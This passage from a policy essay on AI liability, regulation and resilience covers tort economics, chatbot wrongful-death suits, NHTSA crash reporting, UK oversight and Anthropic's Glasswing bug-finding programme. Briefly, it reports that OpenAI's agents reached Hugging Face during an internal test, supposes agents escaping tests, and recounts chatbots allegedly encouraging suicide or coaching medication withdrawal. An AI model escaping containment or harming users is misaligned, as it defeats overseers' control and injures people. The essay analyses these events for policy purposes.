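| Nothing | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $500,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $800,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears the whole cost in the last column, so it spends $200,000 on care. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took less than due care. If the court sets due care at $200,000, the developer spends exactly that and owes no damages, so both rules produce the same amount of care.

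A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence also has to work out which precautions were worth taking, and few people outside the leading developers know that for a frontier model. Under negligence, a court also cannot require care that it has no way to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and the equivalent for a developer might be how closely engineers read odd transcripts.

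A negligence rule also does little to limit how much of an activity takes place. The careful developer in the example still leaves its victims with $400,000 of expected harm, or $4 million if it launches ten such chatbots. Only strict liability makes the developer account for that harm when deciding how many to launch. Even so, negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting.

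Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. In American law, a seller is liable for a product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Someone who claims a design defect usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, so the court considers many of the same questions as in a negligence case. Shavell's economic argument for product liability is that buyers often cannot judge a product's risk, so the market does not reward a firm for reducing it. Buyers who underestimate the risk also buy too much, unless strict liability makes the price reflect the expected harm. People who confide in a chatbot may well underestimate its risk.

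### Liability or regulation?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983, published 1984) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

An advantage of liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know far more about their models than any agency does. This advantage is limited, because in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to recognise what their own agents were doing. Although liability gives a company a reason to investigate, it also discourages the company from writing down what it finds.

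The largest developers can pay for nearly any ordinary harm, such as a death or a data breach, without going bankrupt. But they could not pay for a catastrophe, and a small company or an open-model developer with little revenue could not pay for even much smaller harms.

Whether victims sue depends on whether they know what happened. Families in the chatbot cases often have the conversations, which name the product and record what it told the user. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its July disclosures had not noticed the breaches. Someone whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and would then have only the attacker to sue.

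Liability has a cost advantage when harm is rare, because courts and lawyers start work only after somebody has been hurt. The advantage shrinks as harms multiply. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought claims against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. The states coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, but filed them separately.

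Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. By these tests, the courts look able to handle a chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice, but a model that could help start an epidemic seems to need regulation as well. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using both is generally better than using either alone. The regulator knows too little to set the right standard, and the threat of damages is too weak because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay.

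### When the firm cannot pay

Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if the harm it might cause exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk.

| | Calculation | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
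| Expected harm to society | $100 billion ÷ 1,000 | $100 million |
| Expected liability of the firm | $10 billion ÷ 1,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | | $50 million |

The precaution saves society twice what it costs, but the firm refuses it because it would pay $50 million to avoid $10 million in expected liability. Switching from negligence to strict liability makes no difference, because the firm can lose only $10 billion under either rule. The precaution would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had at least $50 billion to lose.

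Liability still gives the firm a reason to take cheap precautions. If it could remove 80% of the risk for $5 million, it would do so, because it would save $8 million in expected liability. The threat of bankruptcy would therefore lead the firm to spend some money even on preventing a catastrophe, up to $10 million a year in this case. If victims could prove their claim only half the time, the limit would be $5 million.

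One remedy Shavell lists is a tax equal to the expected harm. The firm could pay $100 million a year, though never $100 billion, and it would take the precaution if doing so reduced the tax to zero. But to set this tax, the government has to know that the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can make such an estimate for AI, and much of liability's appeal to people who share their view is that nobody has to estimate anything until the harm has happened and can be measured.

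### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make liability work for harms that no firm could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he starts from the belief that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. He proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss) in smaller cases that reveal it. By February 2026, when he spoke at Harvard, he had combined this with strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

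To see how the punitive damages would work, suppose the flaw in the invented example also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller failure that does $200 million of harm. The catastrophe's expected harm is $100 million a year, of which the firm faces only $10 million. To charge it for the other $90 million, a court would add $9 billion ($90 million ÷ 1%) to the damages for the smaller failure. The firm can just about pay the resulting $9.2 billion. Its expected liability is then $92 million for the smaller failure and $10 million for the catastrophe, which together equal the whole expected harm, so the $50 million precaution is well worth paying for.

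The method requires smaller failures to be much more common than the catastrophe, so it does not work for a catastrophe that comes without warning. If smaller failures were as rare as the catastrophe, the punitive award would have to be $90 billion, which the firm again could not pay.

Weil's case for strict liability rests on the law of abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, where the owner pays for harm even after taking reasonable precautions. The law applies this rule only to uncommon activities that are risky even when done carefully. Few companies train frontier models, so training may qualify, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so it is much harder to call their use uncommon.

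Some critics object to giving tort law such a large role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. This is true in principle, but it depends on whether courts can price those risks correctly.

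In the example, the size of the award depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right punitive award would be $900 million instead of $9 billion. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' and forecasting specialists' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight, and a jury would have to choose between witnesses who disagreed at least that much. Weil's scheme is evidence-triggered in form, since no one pays until actual harm occurs, but the amount they pay is based on a forecast.

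American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. The award in the example is 45 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, names the current limits on punitive damages and the requirement that victims prove negligence as the two main faults in the law. He expects most resistance to come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think the proposal is politically hopeless.

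Weil accepts the most troubling objection, which is that a firm might pay to prevent the small failures that would expose it to punitive damages and leave the large risk alone. Suppose a $5 million patch stops the smaller failure but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. With the patch, the firm's yearly cost is $5 million plus $10 million of remaining liability, far less than the $50 million for a real repair. The firm would buy the patch, and everyone else would lose the warning that the smaller failure would have given them about the catastrophic risk.

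Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. In the example they would not, so the court would award no punitive damages. This removes the firm's reason to hide the warning but gives it no reason to buy the real repair.

### Chatbots in court

The AI cases to reach court so far mostly concern suicide, violence and bad medical advice. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

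The plaintiffs won their most important early success against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A trial would have made more evidence public and might have produced a precedent.

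Other judges do not have to follow the Garcia ruling, and OpenAI is contesting the same points in Florida lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Victims and families say that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also says that ChatGPT is not a product and that nobody should be liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one widow's suit, it has also raised a free-speech defence, which she disputes (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended several complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton,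 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

How courts treat misuse by third parties matters beyond these cases, because many feared catastrophes involve a person using a model to attack others. A terrorist can rarely pay for the harm, and damages do not deter someone who expects to die. Tort law addresses a similar problem through vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for harm done by their employees. Shavell justifies this because the employer often knows more, can control the risk and has more money. A developer has the money and can refuse some requests, but it controls its users far less than an employer controls staff. If it had to pay for every crime that a chatbot made slightly easier, it would have reason to withhold ordinary information from everyone.

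Design claims avoid part of this difficulty by focusing on what the developer could have built. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and that she died as a result. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models make the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a limit that users cannot override, while the guidance on medical advice has less authority. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint alleges that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". If a court accepts this argument, developers' own documents will help define a feasible safer design. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has since discontinued the model.

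Causation may be harder to prove than a defect. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the harm. Suppose two people in a group would have died by suicide anyway, and a chatbot caused one further death. If nobody can tell the three deaths apart, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them is a third, so its developer pays for none of them. If the chatbot caused three further deaths, the chance would be 60%, and the developer would pay for all five. Shavell discusses proportional liability as an alternative, under which the developer would pay a third of the damages for each death in the first case. This gives the right incentive if the court can estimate the share. Chat logs help to distinguish one death from another, but they show more clearly what a person read than why the person acted.

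Lawsuits seem to influence developers. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine suit, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing both companies at the time, so nobody can say how much the suits contributed. Both companies acted only after teenagers had died. If these suits led other developers to prevent similar deaths, there would be little evidence of it.

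A lawsuit can also impose precaution. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, citing the company's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Shavell classes injunctions with regulation because they restrict conduct before harm occurs. A judge who granted this injunction would impose a rule on frontier development that no legislature had debated.

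### What legislatures have changed

American lawmakers have so far preferred disclosure to liability. Senator Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Late amendments removed liability and financial remedies from the frontier bills in California and New York, San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Victims therefore still depend mainly on ordinary tort law. California changed that law in their favour with AB 316, which since January 2026 has prevented defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

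Two federal bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would define AI systems as products and allow product liability claims in federal court. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over professional use of their systems if they published enough about how the systems work.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that a negligent developer had caused harm. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This directive counts software, including AI, as a product and does not require proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They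 can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

These rules counter several of the arguments OpenAI is making in Florida, but only individuals can claim under them, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or lost data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. Most member states also let a producer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That defence could cover some of the hidden failures that worry AI researchers most.

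Claims across borders are even harder. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem without punitive damages. If the firm in the example had to insure against the whole $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so the firm would spend the $50 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it cannot, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance weakens the firm's incentive to take the precaution, because the firm pays the same premium either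 way and no longer risks its own $10 billion.

Tran reports that large insurers are piloting policies for modest AI failures, such as losses from chatbots that make things up, where the victims are identifiable and the damage is measurable. At the same time, insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose policy has such an exclusion may have no cover when its chatbot injures somebody, and may be unable to pay its victims.

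Catastrophic AI risk has almost none of the features that make a risk insurable. Insurers have no record of losses to calculate a premium from, and one flaw in a widely used model could injure all of an insurer's customers at once. If nobody would insure a model, Weil's insurance requirement would amount to a ban on it, imposed because underwriters could not rule out a harm that had never occurred. Governments avoided this for nuclear power by agreeing to cover losses above the limit of private insurance. Tran doubts that taxpayers should do the same for AI companies. If they did, the government would have to judge a model's safety before agreeing to cover it, which is close to the licensing that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

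## How far can existing sector regulators go?

An agency that regulates cars, medicines or credit can judge an AI system's safety more easily than courts and insurers, which often have little to compare it with. The agency knows what harm looks like in its industry, can already demand documents or order a recall, and can measure outcomes such as road deaths. It also doesn't need a view on how dangerous AI is in general. These advantages are the main argument for regulating uses of AI instead of the models behind them, as AEI recommends.

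Assigning AI to sector regulators does not determine whether they wait for evidence before acting. AEI itself gives drug approval as an example of the precautionary principle, because American regulators demand extensive trials before a drug goes on sale. In US road safety, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the cars are on the road. Automated driving is therefore a good test of how a sector regulator that acts mostly on evidence handles AI.

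### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that make or operate automated cars to report their crashes, and it did not need a new AI law to do so. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is based on an older statute that lets the agency require reports from anyone and that covers driving software as vehicle equipment.

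The order applies to two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human has to stay attentive throughout. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash was serious enough:

| | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
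|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | The same, except for tow-aways |
| Report the following month | Most other crashes with property damage | Nothing |
| Crash reports NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The estimates in the last row come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May. The agency estimates that each report takes about two hours. Including updates, the whole industry would spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

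In some respects the order is stricter than the state AI laws. The five days start when a company learns of an allegation, even an unverified one from a newspaper or a lawsuit. NHTSA also publishes the reports, while California and New York keep theirs confidential. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold only three items, but one is the written account of the crash, probably the most informative part.

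### What the reports leave out

NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to investigate, and an investigation can end in a recall. The agency says that the Level 2 reports have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", but it names none in its notice. This makes it hard to tell how much the reports added to the complaints, police reports and news stories that the agency also reads.

The crash reports cannot show how safe the cars are. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. A rise in crashes may therefore only reflect more cars on the road. Comparing companies is also hard because Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may never hear about a crash. A manufacturer that installs better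 recorders will learn of and report more crashes, which will make it look more dangerous.

In 2026 NHTSA considered requests to make companies report mileage and near misses and to have their reports independently verified. It declined all three. It said that its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of problems, not to rate companies' performance, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates. It also said that near-miss reports would add to the burden on companies, and that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh.

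NHTSA's way of collecting crash data seems reasonable if the aim is to find defects, because one alarming crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. It is much less useful for deciding whether the rules on automated cars should be stricter or looser, since that requires a crash rate. This also hurts supporters of the technology, because a company whose cars are safer than human drivers cannot prove it from NHTSA's data.

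NHTSA has also made it harder to tell whether a company that files no reports had no crashes or failed to report them. Until 2025, companies had to file a report every month even if they had no crashes. The agency dropped this requirement to reduce paperwork, so its order now has the same gap as the state AI laws.

Still, NHTSA has revised the order three times since 2021, more often than most regulators revise their rules. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that AI rules should change as regulators learn, but that governing institutions usually favour stability. The current order expires after three years, in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which would make the reporting duty more secure and probably harder to revise.

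### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

At the time, the order required a first report within one day and a second within ten. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video Cruise first gave California's regulators ended when the car first stopped. NHTSA discovered the omission only when it asked Cruise for video and watched it. Cruise described the dragging in an updated report the following month, and maintained that it had done a reasonable review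 in good faith.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reports that NHTSA also opened a defect investigation.

The fines came later and were small. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. SFist (2024) reported that the victim's settlement was between $8 million and $12 million, so the prospect of a lawsuit probably gave Cruise more reason to be careful than the reporting penalties did. The agreement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage and the number of cars it was running. NHTSA does not routinely collect these figures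 from other companies, and it obtained them from Cruise after a failure.

The cars stopped carrying passengers and got new software within about a month, which is fairly good timing for a regime that acts on evidence. The reporting deadline contributed little to this. Officials learned the most important fact because NHTSA could demand the video, whereas the California office that receives AI incident reports has no duty to investigate them.

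California could stop the cars quickly because it had required a licence, which is a precautionary control. NHTSA now wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If the federal rules also replaced state licences, the federal government would need an equally quick way to take a dangerous fleet off the road.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has tried to regulate AI in general through existing regulators. Its government proposed this approach in 2023, without a new agency or statute, for the sake of flexibility and innovation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* recalls its lawyer authors asking at the time whether some issues would be left uncovered by any regulator. At least 13 regulators now have responsibilities involving AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating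 AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 they asked for more money and closer cooperation.

The present UK government promised a law on the most advanced models but has not passed one. Evidence published by Parliament in October 2025 described the consultation as delayed and quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single independent oversight body. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that British law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, so responsibility rests with users instead of designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. The committee wants prior approval for some high-risk systems and an outright ban on some uses. Its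 chair, Alex Sobel, said that protection cannot wait until feared risks become reality. The committee therefore rejects both waiting for harm and relying on existing regulators.

Its case is strongest on harms that victims cannot see. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision. A regulator that relies on complaints will hear little about such cases, however well it knows its industry, but it could still audit employers' decisions. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

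*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government's difficulty in agreeing how far rules should go. Later in October, the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said that independent experts must be able to check developers. For the time being, he asked companies to cooperate, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street).

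### Harms that belong to no sector

Unlike a car's software, a general-purpose model may be used to summarise medical notes, assess loan applications and write code. Suppose an update makes such a model more likely to invent details in long documents, and a hospital, a bank and a law firm each notice a few errors. Their regulators can tell them to check the model's work or stop using it, but each regulator may see too few cases to recognise a common cause, and a hospital regulator usually can't order an AI developer to repair its model. Agencies have rules for particular products, such as those for updating medical AI, but these rules don't cover a chatbot that a doctor consults informally.

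Testing inside an AI company is a bigger problem for sector regulators, because the model has no customers yet and therefore no sector. For example, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face had not bought anything from OpenAI that a consumer or industry regulator could inspect.

NHTSA's order shows that sector regulation can cover products still being tested and harm to people who aren't customers. It applies to prototypes, and it requires a report when a car hits a pedestrian. It can do this because the danger arises on public roads, which are plainly within NHTSA's responsibility. But an AI agent that escapes from a test can reach a code-sharing site, a visa application page or a police tip line, and no single agency is responsible for all of them.

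Attackers can also use a model against organisations that have no connection to its developer. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers, whom investigators had not yet identified, had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Rules on how the department uses AI would not have prevented the attack.

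### Would coordination or a central body be enough?

The usual reply is that existing regulators can coordinate. In Britain, the regulators of data protection, communications, competition and finance already work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In the invented example of the faulty update, regulators who compared their cases might trace the errors to one model. But if the Joint Committee is right that none of them has the power to test a model before release, coordination would not give them that power.

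A central technical body would supply expertise that a hospital or banking regulator can't afford to build. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best example. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The UK's autumn Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. AISI can find problems that developers miss, as its August report on a Claude model showed.

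AISI has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. Even with more money, it could have learned of the warning signs at OpenAI in May only if the company had given it access to the right records.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same conclusion in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that frontier AI can serve many purposes, and lists internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps in British law. The committee recommends that ministers decide which risks are acceptable, with advice from AISI, and that a new regulator enforce the limits. This regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security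 Bill*.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object to the Joint Committee's proposal on the grounds that a single regulator may know too little about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a good reason not to abolish the sector regulators or move their work to a new agency. It is a weaker objection to a regulator that deals with developers and leaves hospitals and law firms to the agencies that know them.

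Such a regulator would, however, govern models as well as their uses, which supporters of use-based rules hoped to avoid. They could still keep much of their approach if the legislature let the regulator inspect developers and receive near-miss reports from the start, but pause a training run only when specified evidence of danger appears. The Commons committee would go further, because it also wants independently scrutinised safety assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

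## What can investment in resilience do?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, because a regulator that can pause a training run cannot repair a hospital's computers, and some attackers will use models that no regulator supervises.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts resilience with "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. Nonproliferation depends entirely on controlling access to the model. If somebody steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train, the protection fails everywhere at once. Resilience spreads defences across society, so an attacker with a capable model still has to get past each target's own protection. The essay's example is phishing, in which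 a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but mail filters, browser warnings and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four kinds:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any sort.
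- Building the capacity that good defence and policy need, through research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules and international cooperation.
- Setting up direct defences, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading power over AI, through more competition, open model releases and several regulators in place of one.

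They call the first three "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously and being ready to change course, though a government cannot reverse the open release of a model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows where such defences act. It traces harm through five steps: the development of an AI capability, its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Controls on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Society can avoid harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend against it so that it succeeds less often, and remedy the damage afterwards. For example, an arms manufacturer worried about phishing could hide its employees'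 contact details (avoid), let very few people open secret files (defend), and keep false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot rely on what he steals (remedy).

Society has to keep choosing among these measures. It must assess the risks and possible responses, put some of those responses into practice, measure the results and begin again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going.

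In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly loss is $100 million. Suppose avoidance cuts the number of attempts by 30%, defence cuts the success rate by 30%, and remedies cut the cost of each success by 30%. The loss falls to 700 × 7% × $700,000, or about $34 million. Access controls that keep the model from nine attackers in ten would do better, until the model leaked:

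| Yearly loss | While access controls hold | After the model leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls only | $10 million | $100 million |
| Resilience only | $34 million | $34 million |
| Both | $3.4 million | $34 million |

The value of the controls therefore depends on how long they last. Resilience also has to keep growing, because if AI increased the number of attempts tenfold, the same defences would leave a loss of $343 million.

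### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software companies already defend themselves in roughly this way. They pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, test their own code automatically and release patches. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because the company lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and healthcare.

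Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That total comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and there is no accompanying figure for how many they repaired.

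There is better information on repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself, and on its public dashboard Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
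| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

About one report in eight had led to a patch. Some of the reports were only days old, and some of the 3,225 sent without independent review will be false alarms. But the main problem is a shortage of people to handle the reports. In May, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

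In October Anthropic began offering a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This gets around the company's shortage of reviewers by leaving the review to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

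Some security experts doubt the whole project. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security vendor VulnCheck, traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also be a sign of success, since Anthropic normally withholds details until a patch exists or a deadline passes, and attackers may have learned of the flaws too late to use them. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

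Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that the company sells a code-scanning product, and so makes money from defending against the threat it publicises.

### The organisations that patch last

A patch works only once it is installed. A company that writes its own software can patch it quickly, and Anthropic says business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A hospital or water company usually has to wait for its supplier, then test the update and install it without interrupting service. Attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* explains, so a released patch may even make these organisations less safe until they install it.

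Waiting for a fix is about to become more dangerous. From January 2027 Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and Google's Project Zero team will move to 30 days a year later. They reason that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will agree separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. That seems sensible, but it leaves flaws open longest in some of the systems where an attack would do the most harm.

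Much of the government's help has been advice. In 2026 the NSA told organisations to keep an inventory of their networks, require more than a password to log in, and install patches, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Shortly before, the agency had warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to probe a type of Siemens controller found in industrial plants. The advice is sound, but a school with no security staff may be unable to follow it. Funding is scarcer than advice. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, chose about 700 participants for a $200 million cybersecurity pilot for schools and libraries, after applicants had asked for $3.7 billion.

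### Did earlier tools favour defenders?

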